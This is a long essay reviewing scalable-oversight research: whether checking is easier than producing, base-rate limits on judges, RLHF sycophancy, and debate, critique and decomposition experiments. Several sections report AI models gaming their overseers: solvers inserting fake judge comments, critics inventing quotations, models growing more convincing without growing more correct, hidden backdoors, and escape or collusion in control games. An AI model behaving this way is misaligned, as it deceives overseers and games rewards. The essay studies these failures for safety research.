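The formal version of the claim comes from complexity theory. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that it can also solve quickly. In satisfiability, an NP problem, the task is to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the formula is true. Fifty variables allow about a quadrillion settings, and all known methods become impractically slow on the hardest large formulas. Checking one proposed setting takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case some problems are easier to check than to solve.

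John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that this proves very little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture implies that judging is easier than producing in cases where judging is easy. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gives a counterexample from outside NP, the task of writing a program that eventually stops running, or halts. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints one word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it halts.

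Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that a supervisor does not need to judge every possible program. He compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, the supervisor would need very precise instruments to judge it, but could instead ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. Whether that program halts depends on whether arithmetic is consistent, so a sensible supervisor would send it back and ask for a simpler one. The supervisor could also demand a proof that the program halts, and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

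This is a good reply to the halting example, but it limits the premise to cases where the producer can do the task in an easily checked way and the supervisor can reject the work without unacceptable loss.

Leike himself gave some exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature. Anyone can compute the hash of a dog picture (a short string of digits derived from the file), but it is very hard to tell whether a given string is the hash of one. If the producer cooperated, the judge could request the picture and recompute the hash, but a producer with something to hide would refuse. When Leike repeated the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a listener pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify them but they are very hard to forge without the secret key. Whether judging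 is easier can therefore depend on who has the relevant information and whether they share it.

For less formal tasks, Leike gave everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers spend much less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it. Wentworth suspects a selection effect in such examples, because work that is easy to judge is also the easiest to outsource and sell. Leike's examples partly support this. Nobody would watch a sport if they couldn't tell who was playing well, and the market for nutritional supplements, which buyers cannot check without a laboratory, is full of poor products.

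Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. In an experiment where separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. The real committees were about 39 per cent of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. So reviewers detect something about quality in roughly a hundredth of the time it takes to write a paper, but the signal is modest. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both committees could favour a paper for the same bad reason.

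In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike made the narrower claim that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about". Wentworth's counterexample does not refute this version. But the narrower claim is no longer a general principle, so its defenders have to establish it separately for each kind of task.

### When the judge is weaker than the producer

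In one sense, judging can never be much harder than producing, because a judge who cannot follow an answer can ignore it, solve the problem and compare the results. One of Wentworth's readers gave a formal version of this argument for yes-or-no questions. Solving the problem does not help a weak judge, who may get it wrong and then reject a correct answer, as Zhou and colleagues observed.

Leike proposes giving the judge an AI assistant. In his 2023 talk, he sorted tasks into levels. People can reliably judge level-one tasks unaided, and level-two tasks with the help of an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, a bug-finding model could help them judge a large program. Judging level-three tasks requires an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on. The levels only have to go far enough to cover much of alignment research.

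With this change, the premise compares a superior machine with a person who has an assistant of similar capability, rather than with an unaided person. If judging is easier than producing, the person and the assistant should have the advantage. But Leike saw a serious difficulty in that people may not know what level a task is on. A system might recognise a level-four task in a training run equipped only for level three, and realise that it could do whatever it liked.

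The approach also assumes that people can confirm a flaw when somebody points it out. Christiano accepts that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software. He argues that this matters less than it seems, because a correct claim that a particular flaw exists is usually easy to check, and AI assistants can supply such claims. As evidence, he mentions the underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He looked at some of the results and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them.

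Wentworth replied that a flaw nobody can recognise would not be recognised as a counterexample either, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. Christiano answered that one can look for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. With software, one can also settle whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. Looking for less extreme cases seems a reasonable test, because if flaws that are impossible to recognise were common, very difficult ones should be common too, and people could find those.

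Another reader raised a problem that the exchange left open. Suppose an assistant points out a flaw, the developers fix it, and they repeat this until the assistant reports no more. The assistant may have reported every flaw, or it may have missed or withheld one. People can check each flaw it reports, but to confirm that none remain they would have to rule out every possible flaw.

Leike discusses a similar problem with prime numbers. A system can easily claim that a large number is prime, but refuting a false claim by finding a divisor may be infeasible. People can instead learn how statistical primality tests work and accept the results as evidence. The harder case is a system with reliable intuitions that it cannot justify. For example, it might correctly predict that a new drug is safe but be unable to explain why. Leike would have people discard such work, whether or not it is correct.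 In terms of the filter described earlier, he accepts a lower $t$ to get a lower $f$. This makes the system less useful and protects people only if they notice that the evidence is missing.

Experience with human judges has hardly tested this premise. In his 2024 talk, Leike said people were not yet weak supervisors, because they could usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good. His January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, describes alignment work as still "on easy mode", because researchers could read and understand what the models produced. The experiments on pairs of language models tested the premise more directly, and most judges caught fewer wrong answers as the producers became stronger.

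### Base rates and convincing mistakes

Even a judge who is almost always right can approve mostly bad work. Suppose a judge accepts every sound answer, rejects every answer with a visible flaw, and is fooled by every answer with a convincing flaw. One answer in a thousand is convincingly flawed. The outcome then depends on how often the system produces sound work:

| | Easier task | Harder task |
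|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 10% | 0.01% |
| Convincingly flawed answers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Answers accepted | 10.1% | 0.11% |
| Sound share of accepted answers | 99% | 9% |
| Judging advantage | +89 points | +9 points |
| Attempts per accepted answer | about 10 | about 900 |

On both tasks, the judge is wrong about one answer in a thousand and has a positive judging advantage. On the harder task, judging raises the share of sound answers about 900-fold, but ten out of eleven accepted answers are still flawed.

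Christiano's advice to reject and ask again does not solve this problem, since the judge sees no reason to reject a convincing mistake. On the harder task, the judge rejects hundreds of visibly bad answers before accepting one, and the one it accepts is usually a convincing mistake. One reader of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) distinguished work that leaves a reviewer unsure from work that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The reader considered only the second kind dangerous, and expected it to be rare with a good reviewer. It is rare in the table, but on the harder task sound work is even rarer.

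If a second, independent check caught 90 per cent of the flaws that had fooled the first judge, without rejecting any sound work, the sound share on the harder task would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the check would have to catch about 99.9 per cent of those flaws.

Training can make the easier task resemble the harder one. Let $s$ be the share of answers that are sound and $c$ the share that are convincingly flawed. Suppose that convincing flaws score $\delta$ points higher with the judge than sound answers do, and that training gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its score, with strength $\beta$. The sound share of the accepted answers becomes

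$$\frac{s}{s + c\,e^{\beta\delta}}$$

If the two kinds of answer have equal scores, $\delta$ is zero and the share stays at 99 per cent on the easier task. The share falls to 50 per cent if $\beta\delta$ is 4.6, and to 9 per cent, the same as on the harder task, if $\beta\delta$ is 6.9. A flawed answer might well score higher than a sound one, because it can include whatever the judge finds most persuasive without having to fit the facts.

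### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported such an effect in people. Subjects had between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems. With a reward model trained for the reading task, the subjects' error rate on that task rose from 42.9 per cent before RLHF to 58.5 per cent after it. With a general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences, it rose from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent. According to Wen and colleagues, training made the model more convincing without making it better at the task. People accepted many more wrong answers after training, and on the reading questions they were more often completely confident when they did.

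*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports major bugs in the code behind these numbers, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. In the programming experiment, a solution had to pass only the two easiest tests for each problem to earn a reward, and a wrong program can easily do that. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They have not ruled out the effect elsewhere, but the original study is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

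A smaller result, described by Leike in 2024, suggests that answers can become harder to judge even when the training reward is accurate. His team at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems correctly, and gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. People's judgments became less accurate as training went on. The team reversed this trend by also training the model to convince a small checker model, but the model then solved fewer problems than it could have. The problems were easy and the time limit was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work.

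The evidence is better for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes it worse. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $r$ be the answer's score from the reward model. If training reweights the original model's answers exponentially by score, the probability of a sycophantic answer changes by

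$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

This is the formula for the judging advantage on a single question, with agreement in place of quality. If agreeable answers tend to get higher scores, selecting for high scores makes the model more agreeable.

When training is weak, only the average scores matter. Sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect even if most agreeing answers score badly. A model that almost never endorsed the false belief before training will change little, because the change in its probability of agreeing is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original probability.

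The bias in the scores comes from the people who label the data. If 60 per cent of them prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, the reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.41 points higher. The overall bias depends on the average lead across all such pairs, so it can go against the majority preference in most pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99 per cent prefer the correction in the tenth. The agreeing answers' average lead is then −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. This assumes that labellers' choices fit the reward model's formula, but real choices fit it only approximately.

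Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might prefer answers that agree with the user. Such answers can feel more supportive, and a labeller may share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though Shapira and colleagues have not tested this.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of $N$ ordinary answers to these prompts, sycophancy rose as $N$ increased. On the other prompts, it fell.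 Overall, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it. To apply it, developers would need to know which of the user's beliefs are false and reliably detect when a response agrees with them. The detector would be another judge, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

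### Properties that nobody checks

A judge can be right about everything they check and still miss something important. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that if he researched in depth something in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He and Christiano once argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners had such flaws. Since buyers do not notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth expects the same problem with alignment work delegated to AI, because people do not know what to look for.

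He adds several cases where a judge would struggle even with plenty of time. He cannot write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, because he does not fully understand those values. If a hundred people each build one part of a product and the product fails, one of them may never find out whether their part caused the failure. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics in a medical paper, but cannot tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. The judge lacks a clear standard in the first case and information in the other two, so a more intelligent judge would not necessarily do better in any of them.

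The natural reply is that judging only has to be easier than producing, and nobody claimed it was easy. Wentworth's refrigerator may have hidden flaws, but he is still far better at choosing a refrigerator than at building one. One of his readers pointed out that enough research would reveal ways to improve almost any product. Buyers have limited time to choose, and imperfect products can still improve their lives.

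This successfully defends the first premise, but not the argument for safe oversight. A refrigerator can be worth buying despite its flaws, while one overlooked flaw in an AI system could be disastrous. Wentworth similarly argued that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would then be competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching misconduct is enough to make delegation useful, as it is with fraud. That is plausible when the harm from each undetected case is limited and people can correct it later, but not when a single failure is irreversible.

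Leike's own caveats include examples of the same problem. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who does not know about this technique could read malicious training code carefully and still approve it. Running suspicious code may also be too dangerous if it could break out of its test environment. Leike conceded that if people can't run the code, they might find it easier to rewrite it than to discover a hidden flaw.

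By 2024, Leike was more hopeful about detecting deception. He argued that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch an agent of similar size. But this argument assumes the judging advantage where it is most in doubt, and it concerns a monitor no weaker than the agent. In his 2026 essay, he reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He did not know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with available labels do not benefit from reasoning, so they may be poor tests of the methods.

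### The premise that survives

What remains is a claim about a particular kind of task, a particular judge (with whatever help they have) and a particular system after training. The judge must be able to accept enough sound work to be useful while keeping the flawed share of accepted work below some tolerable limit $\tau$. If $s$ is now the share of all outputs that are sound and accepted, and $c$ the share that are flawed and accepted, the condition is

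$$\frac{c}{s+c} \leq \tau$$

"Flawed" has to include every defect that matters for the intended use, even those nobody thought to check for. A positive judging advantage is not enough to meet the condition, as the harder task in the table shows.

How much error is tolerable depends on whether the output will be tested before anyone relies on it. If a system suggests research ideas that people then test, one sound idea in eleven might be an excellent result. If the output is an argument that a new AI system is safe to deploy, there may be no later test, so $\tau$ would have to be very small.

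Checking whether the condition holds requires estimating how often the judge accepts flawed work. Leike proposed a randomised trial for this in 2023. Researchers take real answers, add a flaw to some of them, and show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. They can compare how often evaluators find the flaws with and without an assistant. The method needs no answer key, because the researchers know which flaws they added. However, evaluators may learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaws, and the planted flaws may differ from those that a system produces after training.

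Such a trial could be large enough for the easier task in the table. On that task, evaluators would have to examine about 2,700 representative flawed answers without accepting any before researchers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of accepted work was sound. On the harder task, they would have to examine about three million.

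## Weak judges helped by debate, critique and decomposition

When producers were strong, the share $f$ of flawed answers that Zhou and colleagues' judges accepted rose towards the share $t$ of sound answers they accepted. Oversight protocols are meant to separate the two shares again by changing what the judge sees. A capable model does part of the checking, and the judge rules on something easier than the original answer.

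### Four ways to organise the judging

The baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it before deciding. Experimenters usually make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the model's answer will be correct half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so the same judge would be as accurate as the model. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did much better on exam and reading questions than either the assistant or the people alone.

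Critique adds a model that looks for flaws, which the judge then checks, as in Leike's bug-finding example. This assumes that the critic notices flaws the judge would miss, and that the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which critics helped people find errors in summaries and code but sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

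In debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent while an equally capable opponent looks for its weakest point. The judge only has to recognise that point once the opponent has exposed it. If the premise holds, models trained to win debates should learn to argue for the truth.

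Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that the judge can check one at a time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when several small checks are better than one large one. In one of their cases, a reviewer checks the product of two matrices by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and comparing the results, which is less work than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most about 3 per cent of the time if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A correct product must also pass all five, and it does so 86 per cent of the time if the model and the reviewer handle each check correctly 97 per cent of the time.

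Random checks work much less well when a false claim is wrong in only one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and violates one. A random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the violation, so a reviewer would need 149 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Checking each requirement once would take only 50 checks. If each check were 97 per cent reliable, a perfect schedule would pass all 149 random checks only 1 per cent of the time.

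People have also struggled to do the small checks consistently. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Combining verdicts is even harder when the pieces of evidence are correlated.

### Whether lies are harder to defend

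*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how persuasive language models were when arguing for true and false claims. Both were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth, and such people were rare. Participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a language model than when it was a human, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. These conversations were one-sided, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, in which an opponent could point out what the listener had missed.

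That opponent has to know where the lie is, which can be hard in a long argument. Suppose an argument has a million steps, grouped into tens, hundreds and so on. One debater says which of the ten largest parts contains a mistake, the other defends that part by splitting it into ten again, and after six rounds the judge has only one step to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) confirms in a formal model that a judge needs to read very little of the transcript, even for complex questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

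Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. For example, a dishonest debater might present a 100-step derivation in physics which concludes that a machine can run forever without fuel. An honest physicist knows that a step must be wrong but may be unable to say which. If the physicist has to guess, the judge will find nothing wrong with the challenged step 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state this obfuscated-argument problem in terms of computing time. The dishonest side can quickly produce an argument that the honest side would need exponential time to refute.

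The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but the other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only estimates the probability that each part is true. In the physics example, it could give every step 99 per cent. The prover must then pick a part and claim that the estimate for it is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it gains little from this.

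The remedy guarantees that an honest estimator can defeat any false argument, but it guarantees success for a true argument only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. In the filter's terms, the protocol keeps $f$ low for all arguments but keeps $t$ high only for stable ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a protocol for problems with stable decompositions and proved that no other protocol that only asks the human judge questions can do better on them. The remaining limit therefore comes from the problems, and a better protocol of this kind would not remove it.

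These proofs also assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the judge gets a limited share of such questions wrong. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much debate helps real judges.

### Hidden evidence and useful critics

The first clear successes came from experiments in which the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text to the judge, and the advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested maths, coding and logic problems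 that the judge could see in full. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and it did not consistently beat judges who answered the question on their own.

Elasky and colleagues studied when arguments help a judge who already has all the information. A strong model solved a programming or visual logic problem, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy baseline, the judge saw only the solver's argument. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

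| Solver and critic | Judge | Solver's own accuracy | Judge's own accuracy | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

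The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. A weak judge needs this kind of change, which lowers $f$ and leaves $t$ roughly unchanged.

Whether a pair showed a gain depended on whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the two pairs without a gain, it could not. The solver's lead over the judge does not explain the pattern, since it was larger for the last pair than for the first. The solver's own judging advantage does not explain it either, since all the strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs without a gain.

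Those judges also responded differently to the critic. In a sample of their correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem on its own 67 to 82 per cent of the time under consultancy, but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time once a critic was added. It summarised the two sides' claims instead of checking who was right. In the successful pairs, nearly all judges kept checking, and they scored within 3 points of the critic.

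Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds left 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts unchanged, so debate added little to critique here. The explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The critics were also free to give their own views, so the experiment did not test deliberately misleading critics. A judge that ends up about as accurate as its critic may do badly with a misleading one.

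### Debate as a training reward

A judge whose verdicts serve as a training reward also has to withstand optimisation pressure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic helps with this. They trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. On its own it solved about two thirds of the problems, and the model in training soon overtook it.

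In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on every exchange. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the decline is also useful, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

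The baseline model had learned to insert fake judge or critic comments into its solutions. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

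Some of the difference may simply be due to slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep training stable, and only half of the training examples taught the model to write solutions. A model that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn to fool the judge. Slower training would not obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50–150 words, but they expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even a critic told to admit when a solution was right soon learned to attack everything, because it was rewarded only for winning.

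The problem was worse with a judge that had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. The critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. When the solver could reply, this judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been with a single critique, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics. So an extra round of debate can compensate for a weaker judge, at least while the two sides are evenly matched.

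In an experiment that bears directly on debate's premise, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. When trained only to classify solutions, the critic learned to tell correct ones from incorrect ones accurately. When trained to persuade the judge, it improved only slowly. Even in mathematics, knowing the truth did not make it easy to defend, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble still recognising sound arguments on subjective questions.

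### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave people and language models the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, with three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, also took account of judges' prior beliefs.

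The human judges picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy left a separate group's accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but more than half of it only brought the judges up to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores is probably a fairer estimate of what debate added.

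Judges were correct more often when they were more confident. Across the people who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3 per cent of verdicts were correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were correct, but only about a quarter of verdicts were that confident. Combining independent verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence also helped, raising accuracy from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

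The results for language models are more mixed than the paper's title implies. These are the scores when the researchers did not instruct the models to hold any particular belief, next to those of the human judges:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
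| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the human judges and GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma clearly got worse. But the models could already answer most of the questions, while the people knew little about the topics, so the models had much less room to improve. GPT-5.2 closed 37 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy, and people closed 28 per cent. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that people are inherently better judges, though it does show that a debate can make a small model abandon correct answers.

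Carro and colleagues made the models start with false beliefs by putting those beliefs in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept them, and its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after the debate. When it started with a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91 to 93 per cent, so debate strengthened whatever belief it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its false beliefs more often, and its accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent. A model that keeps an instructed belief may just be following instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how it would treat its own mistakes.

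### Agreement and shared mistakes

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge should not have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. In their protocol, two models that disagree try to find the truth together. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the crux (the premise or step on which the disagreement depends), and keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge sees the whole exchange.

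Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges were much weaker and answered only about 20 per cent correctly alone. These are the average results:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who argue independently | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
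| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

One of the two models was always right, so choosing between them at random would score 50 per cent. The judges in the debates did no better than that. On one set of very hard questions, one judge was right only 33 per cent of the time.

The reason why collaboration did better is visible in a simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' formula. Let $P_{\text{both right}}$ be the probability that the models end up agreeing on the right answer, $P_{\text{disagree}}$ the probability that they still disagree, and $q$ the probability that the judge then picks the right one. The judge's accuracy is about

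$$P_{\text{both right}} + q \, P_{\text{disagree}}$$

In a debate with fixed positions, the models always disagree, so accuracy is $q$, which is close to one half for a weak judge. In the collaborative version, the models agreed at least 96 per cent of the time, and the judge that Jiang and colleagues examined adopted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore contributed almost nothing to the accuracy, which was that of the two models.

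It is doubtful that the method counts as oversight, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and a judge that accepts nearly every consensus would also accept a dishonest one. The method also did not reliably find the better answer. The open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67.6 per cent together, while Kimi alone scored 64.9. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 56.5 per cent together, while Claude alone scored 64.4. GPT-4o switched answers in 86 per cent of its moves and went from a right answer to a wrong one in 36 per cent of them. When the judge was more capable, debate beat the method by about 3 points.

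The question selection also removed every case where both models made the same mistake. Models that share an error have nothing to debate, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more credible. Elasky and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Their critics were copies of the solver, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions.

Adding judges does little if they share their errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that the make-up of a panel mattered more than its size. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers (16.5 per cent of the time) more often than wrong ones (8.6 per cent). The reverse was true in panels of different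 models, where judges in the minority gave up wrong answers 27.8 per cent of the time and right ones 11.1 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

### When the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in capability between the two sides. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

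$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model received a rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in four games. Engels and colleagues then compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points higher:

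| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side from a transcript | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but it is the only game in which a random choice succeeds half the time. Its judging advantage at this distance is 1.7 points.

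The trends behind these numbers are more encouraging for debate. On one set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters, presumably because their opponents had also improved. Better judges therefore improved oversight. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors, although these were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues caution that capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

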